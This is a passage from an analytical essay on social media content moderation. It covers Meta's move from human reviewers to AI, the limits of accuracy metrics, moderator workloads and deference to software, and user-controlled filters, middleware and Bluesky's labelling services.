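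The most important missing detail is who decided which answers were right. When Meta measures its precision, one or two people relabel each sampled post, and a third settles any disagreement. If it tests its AI in a similar way, a mistake that most reviewers share will count as a correct answer. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the models also learned from reviewers' past decisions. This training could make a model better than a typical reviewer, because different people's careless mistakes tend to cancel out. But the model would still learn the errors reviewers share, just as earlier classifiers learned from their labellers to misread African American English.

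Even a good test result applies only to the model Meta tested. The Decoder reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

Results from the live platforms are encouraging but incomplete. Instagram's precision rose from the third quarter of 2025 to June 2026. By then, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The shift to AI therefore did not cause a general collapse in accuracy, but precision doesn't count missed violations, and Meta doesn't publish separate figures for AI and human reviewers.

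Meta also credits language models with reducing nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11 percent of views to 0.07–0.08 percent in half a year. But Meta had announced in March that it would start using AI to measure how common violations are, so the new method could account for part of the fall. In 2025, a change in how Meta trained its human reviewers was enough to raise the same figure.

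Meta is also changing the human review teams it compares its AI with. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report in which one employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. If the remaining reviewers have less time for each post, they will probably make more mistakes, and the AI's lead over them could grow even if the AI does not improve.

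### Seconds per decision

Many commercial moderators work under conditions that make good judgement difficult. Blackwell describes outsourced workers in poorer countries who review hundreds of items a day for low wages. They have to memorise complicated rules that change often, and make each decision in seconds. A person can in principle work out that "I'll kill you if you spoil the ending" is a joke between friends, but perhaps not in five seconds and without the rest of the conversation.

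Giving human moderators more time wouldn't settle every case. Even the native speakers who labelled Arabic comments for research on sexism disagreed on nearly a third of the test comments. When reasonable people disagree this often, the result of a human review depends partly on which reviewer gets the post.

Reviewers can also lean consistently towards one side. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review site. A customer might complain about bad service, and the business might reply by citing the site's rule against malicious reviews. Businesses usually know the rules better and can present more evidence, which may make them sound more credible than they are.

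The team asked 50 people to read such disputes and say on a five-point scale which party they supported. Some disputes contained a particular sign of power, such as an appeal to the rules, a threat of punishment or an offer of compensation. People who judged the disputes without help showed five biases, all in favour of the more powerful party. With so few participants, the size of each bias is uncertain, and deciding who is right about a restaurant bill differs from recognising hate speech. But the disputes resemble many on social media, where a celebrity or a company may know better than an ordinary user how to phrase a complaint.

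Moderating content can also harm the people who do it. Blackwell describes constant exposure to objectionable material, and the writer Charles Arthur, quoted by Heer, says that moderators who continually see the worst of it are traumatised. Neither measures how many moderators become ill. Arthur thinks Meta's critics leave it no good option, because they object both when people do this work and when software replaces them. But a critic can, without contradiction, want software to handle known footage of killings and people to review disputed jokes and account bans.

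Heavy workloads harm users as well as moderators, since tired moderators judge less carefully. Li and colleagues cite research in which heavy workloads impaired moderators' attention and judgement. Hiring more reviewers and giving each fewer posts would help both groups, but it would remove much of the saving that makes outsourced human review attractive to companies.

### Which cases should go to people?

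Most large platforms already combine software with people, so the practical question is how to divide the work. Sending people only the uncertain cases works well if the software is reliable on the rest. But Perspective once gave the harmless sentence "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95 percent. If a platform automatically removed everything above 90 percent, no reviewer would see that sentence. Coded hate with a very low score would also escape review.

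A platform can find such mistakes by also having people review a random sample of the decisions the software was confident about, including decisions to leave posts up. It could take larger samples in languages where the software is known to do badly. Barnoy's data have a similar gap because they include only comments that a professional reviewed.

Cases can also be divided by what is at stake. Meta says that people will continue to make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and handle reports to the police. Software will take over repetitive reviews of graphic material, and areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their methods. This division is sensible in principle, but the promise about accounts covers only appeals, so software can still disable an account first. Many of the users who wrote to the Oversight Board also doubted that anybody had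 read their appeals.

Software is better than people at some of this work. In one of Meta's early tests, AI stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. Each of these would have looked harmless to a reviewer. A similar check might have helped Athenia Rodney, whom Meta banned after hackers took over her accounts.

Barnoy suggests using AI to sort comments, professionals to apply the rules in risky cases, and users to show what a community will tolerate. A platform could learn from its users that they accept rude jokes, but, as the doxxing comment shows, it shouldn't let them vote on whether to reveal somebody's address.

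### Do reviewers defer to the machine?

Human review adds little if the reviewer simply accepts the software's suggestions. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which moderators relied too much on algorithmic advice and made decisions very similar to the algorithm's. Their own experiment tested a milder version of this by having one group judge the disputes alone while another also received advice that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had actually prepared the advice from human moderators' judgements, so that its quality wouldn't depend on a particular model.

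The advice reduced most of the biases towards the powerful party, but it strengthened one and introduced another. People were especially willing to support the weaker party when the advice explained what was wrong with the stronger party's case. Because the advice was deliberately good, the experiment can't show whether people would have rejected bad advice. It also had no group that received the same advice under a human name, at least in its main comparison, so the "AI" label may have made no difference.

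Evidence from working platforms is mixed. YouTube's reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter, so they did not always defer to the software. OpenWeb's professionals disagreed with the AI on four of Barnoy's ten comments. But YouTube's reviewers had apparently approved many of the mistaken removals of Syrian war footage.

Accuracy figures can hide a reviewer's deference to the software. Suppose the software flags 1,000 posts and 910 of the flags are correct. A reviewer who approves every flag without reading the post is right 91 percent of the time. A careful reviewer who catches 45 of the 90 mistakes but wrongly clears 18 violating posts is right 94 percent of the time. The two look almost equally good to a manager, even though the careful reviewer prevented 45 wrongful removals.

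A better test would be to add posts with known wrong flags to reviewers' queues and count how many they catch. Companies that train new models on reviewers' decisions have an extra reason to run this test, because if reviewers had approved an older system's mistakes, the new model would learn those mistakes as human judgement.

### What moderation professionals say is failing

Blackwell held design workshops with 33 people who work on moderation in technology companies and civil society, from part-time moderators to corporate vice presidents. They agreed that good moderation is principled, consistent, contextual, proactive, transparent and accountable, and said that technology companies repeatedly fail to achieve this.

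Blackwell describes complaints about both human and automated moderation. Companies try to write one set of rules for the whole world, and end up with vague policies based on Western assumptions. Automated enforcement then makes things worse for people those rules already serve badly. Safety teams get too little money because their aims conflict with the company's business interests, and workers feel overburdened and cut off from their closest colleagues. Blackwell concludes that companies put new technology and rapid growth ahead of users' safety, and wants moderation workers to organise for change.

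The accounts of 33 professionals can't show how many wrong decisions a platform makes, and people who work in user safety stand to benefit from better funding for it. But they know things outsiders rarely learn, partly because companies make staff sign strict confidentiality agreements. Their account also fits the 2020 figures, in which results depended as much on what YouTube and Facebook chose to prioritise as on whether people or software reviewed the posts.

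Consistency and attention to context are hard to combine. Software can apply the same rule to a million posts, while a person with enough time can notice that one of them is a joke. Replacing the software with hurried contractors would lose much of the consistency and add little attention to context. For reviewers to take context into account, a company would have to give them more time, the surrounding conversation and the authority to overrule the software.

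## Would filters that users set themselves restore control?

Filters that users set themselves give readers more control over what they see, but they do little for someone whose post or account a platform has removed. Many rely on the same kinds of classifier as platform-wide moderation and make the same mistakes. They also hide a post only from the people who use them, so someone targeted by a lie can filter it out, but others can still read it.

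### Word lists and sliders

A word filter hides every post that contains a word on the reader's list. A sensitivity slider usually relies on a classifier, and moving it in effect sets a personal threshold for hiding posts. Other people can still see the posts these tools hide.

In 2021 the chip maker Intel demonstrated Bleep, a program that mutes abuse in video game voice chat and has a separate slider for each kind, such as misogyny. Some gamers welcomed it, but others objected to a company turning racism into a setting. Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* that much of the anger was about the option to hear "most" or "all" of some kind of abuse. The streaming service Twitch has similar sliders but labels them by how much they filter out, and these did not provoke the same reaction.

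The same team interviewed 24 social media users while they tried an on-off switch for "toxic" posts, a word filter and two sliders on a mock feed. Most understood the word filter at once but saw problems with it. An Australian said that a word others find obscene is usually friendly where he lives. Another man said he could invent 20 or 30 ways to write a blocked word, and one woman felt uncomfortable typing a slur into her own list.

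The sliders were more confusing. People didn't know what the system counted as "toxic" or why it rated one insult as worse than another. Examples of what each level would hide made the levels clearer but also exposed people to the abuse they were trying to avoid.

Many participants worried more about missing something than about seeing offensive posts. A comedian who had received rape threats wanted to keep seeing such messages because they might warn her of an attack. Others didn't want the work of setting filters. A physical therapist who used social media to relax at lunch said, "this is supposed to be fun!" The researchers had picked people who seemed familiar with these tools or likely to benefit from them, so typical users may have even less patience.

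Better tools can reduce the work of filtering. In 2022 Jhaver and others built FilterBuddy for creators of videos and other content. According to *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of disabled users' experiences, it adds spelling variants, previews what a filter would catch, and lets creators import and share word lists. But a creator's filter removes comments for everyone who visits the creator's page, so it gives the creator more control and subjects commenters to another moderator they didn't choose.

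### Who wants to choose?

Jhaver and Zhang (2023), in *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?*, surveyed 984 American adults in late 2022. They asked whether platforms should take down certain kinds of post for everyone, whether platforms should offer personal settings for them, and which of the two people would choose:

| | Support a ban for everyone | Support personal settings | Would choose personal settings over a ban |
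|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 72.8% | 69.9% | 52.4% |
| Violent content | 73.1% | 72.6% | 52.0% |
| Sexually explicit content | 66.2% | 72.1% | 55.3% |

Other papers, including *Take the Power Back* (2026), which is about filtering hate speech on Instagram, cite this survey as evidence that users prefer personal tools. That is a generous reading. With 984 participants, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the public may be evenly divided on hate speech and violent content. The last column also includes people who want no moderation at all, since they could choose personal settings and turn them off. For hate speech, at least 43 percent of participants must have supported both a ban and personal settings.

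Strong supporters of free speech had 2.7 times the odds of choosing personal settings for hate speech. People who thought hate speech has a powerful effect on others were more likely to choose a ban, which makes sense because a personal filter doesn't change what anyone else reads. The University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* reports that most people surveyed want physical threats and defamation restricted.

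### A biased classifier behind a slider

Twitch lets streamers moderate their live chat with AutoMod, which has filters for several kinds of discrimination, each with five settings. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod between December 2024 and January 2025 by sending more than 107,000 comments to chats that nobody else could see.

Even at the strictest setting, AutoMod caught only 22 percent of the hateful messages. On two collections of hateful messages without slurs, it caught 6 to 7 percent. Once a filter was on, making it stricter improved the results by only 1.1 percent. When the researchers replaced the name of the group with a slur in 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed, it caught all of them.

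AutoMod also flagged 89.5 percent of a set of harmless messages that used sensitive expressions to educate or encourage people, and 98.5 percent at its strictest setting. This was a deliberately hard test, with messages written by a language model around 20 expressions. In the main test, AutoMod flagged 16 percent of the harmless messages.

A streamer who wants to discuss such subjects could set AutoMod to allow the expressions, but abusive viewers could then use them too. A slider only moves the threshold, so if the classifier scores a proud message about being gay above a coded insult, no setting will block the insult and still allow the message.

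Users can correct some of a classifier's mistakes. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 online workers to write keyword rules for when to trust a toxicity classifier. With these rules, the classifier's flags were more often correct. But on Reddit comments, which differed from the classifier's training data, the classifier and rules together did no better than keyword rules alone. The workers were paid to search through comments and test their rules, which few people would do for their own feed.

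### Choosing another moderator

Instead of setting filters themselves, users could choose an organisation to do it for them. They could do this through middleware, which is outside software that ranks, labels or hides a platform's posts on users' behalf. A Stanford group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama brought the idea wide attention in 2020. *The Future of Platform Power* (Keller, 2021) gives hypothetical examples, such as a version of Facebook suitable for children and run by Disney, or a view of YouTube chosen by a group linked to Black Lives Matter.

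Keller supports the idea but thinks several problems could stop it from working, including the cost. Facebook employs tens of thousands of people to moderate posts in dozens of languages, and a small competitor can't. Competitors could share basic facts, such as a translation of a suddenly popular Brazilian song, but if they also shared judgements, everyone might end up with the same moderation again. In the early 2000s, the Internet Content Rating Association hoped that churches, health groups and others would rate websites for their followers. The raters never appeared, because the work was hard and unpaid. Language models should make this work much cheaper now, but somebody still has to check their decisions.

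Another problem is privacy, because a user can let a middleware company read their own posts, but their friends haven't agreed to this. Keller estimates that without access to posts that friends share privately, a company may miss content from over 80 percent of users on Facebook. But allowing access would send people's private posts to companies they have never heard of.

Middleware also needs the platform's cooperation. *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) describes Block Together, which let Twitter users share lists of blocked accounts until Twitter stopped them from exporting the lists. Block Party, which blocked or muted accounts in bulk, switched to a different product after Twitter began charging for access to its data. Users lost both tools because of decisions by Twitter, the company they were trying to depend on less.

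### How a Bluesky label reaches the reader

The social network Bluesky built outside moderation into its design. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, describe how it works:

1. A server stores the author's post, and the network adds it to a public stream of new posts.
2. A labelling service finds the post in the stream, or receives a report about it, and gives it a label such as "rude" or "porn". The label goes into a public log.
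3. The reader's settings link each label to an action. "Hide" keeps the post out of the feed, "warn" puts a warning in front of it, and "ignore" shows the label but leaves the post in view. The service suggests a default, which the reader can change.
4. The software that assembles the reader's feed carries out the action.

On Bluesky, two people can see the same labelled post differently. Anyone can start a labelling service, but it affects only the people who subscribe to it. Bluesky's own service applies to every user by default and can also take posts down.

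Bluesky publishes its labels, so Singh and colleagues could measure how quickly they arrive. In 2025 the median "porn" label arrived within 7.1 seconds of the post, but the median "rude" label took 8.4 days, probably because people had to review those posts. A reader who chooses to hide rude posts will often have seen them long before they are labeled.

The researchers agreed with 84 percent of the labels they checked. But even the strictest settings can't hide a post that nobody has labelled, and among 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Bluesky had labelled only 22 percent of those the researchers considered harmful. The 22 percent figure is a rough estimate, since a random sample probably contains few harmful posts and the researchers judged the posts themselves.

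Outside services could fill these gaps, but the early ones had mixed results. According to Hogg and colleagues, volunteer teams struggled with the number of requests, and some disbanded because of disagreements.

Bluesky (2026) reported that it grew from 25.94 million to 41.41 million users in 2025. This shows that a network with these choices can attract people. But everyone who joins gets Bluesky's own moderation service, and the total doesn't show how many users have changed a setting or subscribed to another service.

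### Filters written in plain language

A user may want to hide posts that mock disabled people but keep posts in which disabled people describe being mocked. A word filter can't reliably tell these apart, but a language model given the user's instructions may be able to.

*Bonsai* (2025) describes a system in which a language model compares each post with the user's written preferences and decides whether to show it and how prominently. The developers also instruct the model to include plenty of neutral posts for variety and to leave out anything clearly harmful, so part of the feed still reflects their judgement.

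*PILOT* (2025) describes a system that gives the model less power. When a user makes a request, the model suggests up to eight filters or ranking weights, and each takes effect only after the user accepts it. The model never ranks the posts itself. Users can inspect the rules and predict their effects, but fixed rules are worse at handling posts that nobody foresaw.

People also find it hard to say what they want. *Promptimizer* (2025) argues that they start with a vague idea and refine it as they see what the filter does. The system in *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) is designed to help by turning a complaint into a precise rule. Its instructions include "Block anime" as an example of a rule that is too broad, and a rule against sexually suggestive anime as a better one.

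*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes keeping a list of the user's past instructions, with buttons to strengthen or weaken each one. This would help with unwanted posts that get through, because users can see them. But users can't see the harmless posts that a filter hides unless it also lists them.

These projects show that such filters are technically possible, but not that millions of people would keep them up to date. Written instructions may not remove a model's bias either, since the definition of hate speech that Wang and Song supplied didn't reliably do so.

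### One harassing post, three kinds of control

Suppose a man falsely posts that Dana, who owns a café, spits in her customers' food. He adds her home address and urges people to visit her. Without moderation, 10,000 people would see the post, including Dana.

Under a platform-wide rule, Dana reports the post and the company decides whether it is harassment. If the company removes the post, nobody can see it, and the author can appeal. If the company rejects her report, the post stays visible to everyone.

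Dana could use a personal filter to block the name of her café. She would no longer see the post, but the other 9,999 people would still see the lie and the address. She would also miss customers' questions, and perhaps a warning that somebody was on the way to her house.

Dana could instead report the post to an anti-harassment group that runs a labelling service. If the group labels the post and 300 of the 10,000 people have chosen to hide posts with its label, the other 9,700 will still see it.

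| | Platform-wide rule | Dana's filter | Third-party service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | The company | Dana | The group |
| Who applies it to the post? | The company's software or reviewers | The filter software | The group's software or volunteers |
| Who chooses whether the rule covers them? | Nobody, except by leaving | Dana | Each reader |
| How many people still see the post? | None, if the company removes it | 9,999 | 9,700 |
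| What can the author do? | Appeal to the company | Nothing, and he may never know | Ask the group to withdraw the label |

A platform can combine automated moderation, human review and user-set filters, as Bluesky does. According to Bluesky's *2025 Transparency Report Overview*, software catches spam and child exploitation, and a person reviews reports of harassment. If someone posts Dana's address, she could hide the post from her own feed while she waits for a review, but only a rule that applies to everyone can keep the address from people who might use it.

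### What readers can't decide for others

A filter works only on posts that the platform has left up, so it couldn't have restored Nyome Nicholas-Williams's portrait after Instagram removed it, or Camille Hanson's accounts after Meta banned them. Jhaver and Zhang suggest that platforms could remove less of the borderline material and let people decide whether to see it. A photograph like Nicholas-Williams's might then have stayed up for anyone who didn't mind partial nudity. Meta had accused Hanson of fraud, which isn't a matter of taste, so she needed a fair hearing whatever settings her followers used.

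Personal tools can also shift moderation work from companies to the people who suffer the most abuse. In Columbia University's *A Conversation on Middleware and User Control*, a panelist named Sylvain argued that focusing on the user "doubles down on the problem", because platforms know much more than users do and exploit the difference. Users have this disadvantage when they move a filter's slider without knowing what its classifier misses.

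Several of Fukuyama's critics argued in 2021 that middleware wouldn't reduce toxic content and might make it worse. Fukuyama replied that neither governments nor companies have a legitimate right to suppress such speech. His reply is strongest for political opinions, the main subject of his proposal, but it doesn't help Dana, whose problem is that strangers have her address.

Most of the people Jhaver and colleagues interviewed wanted both personal settings and a minimum standard for everyone. All agreed that platforms should remove calls to violence. Child abuse images also need a common rule, because circulating them harms the child even if every viewer has chosen to see them.

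Bluesky limits its users' choices where national law requires it. It runs separate labelling services for five countries, and people who connect from those countries can't change the settings. By the time Singh and colleagues did their audit, the German service had issued 68 labels, the Turkish one 31 and the Brazilian one 16, nearly all of them to hide posts or accounts. These numbers are tiny, but governments can still restrict what people see on a network built around user choice.
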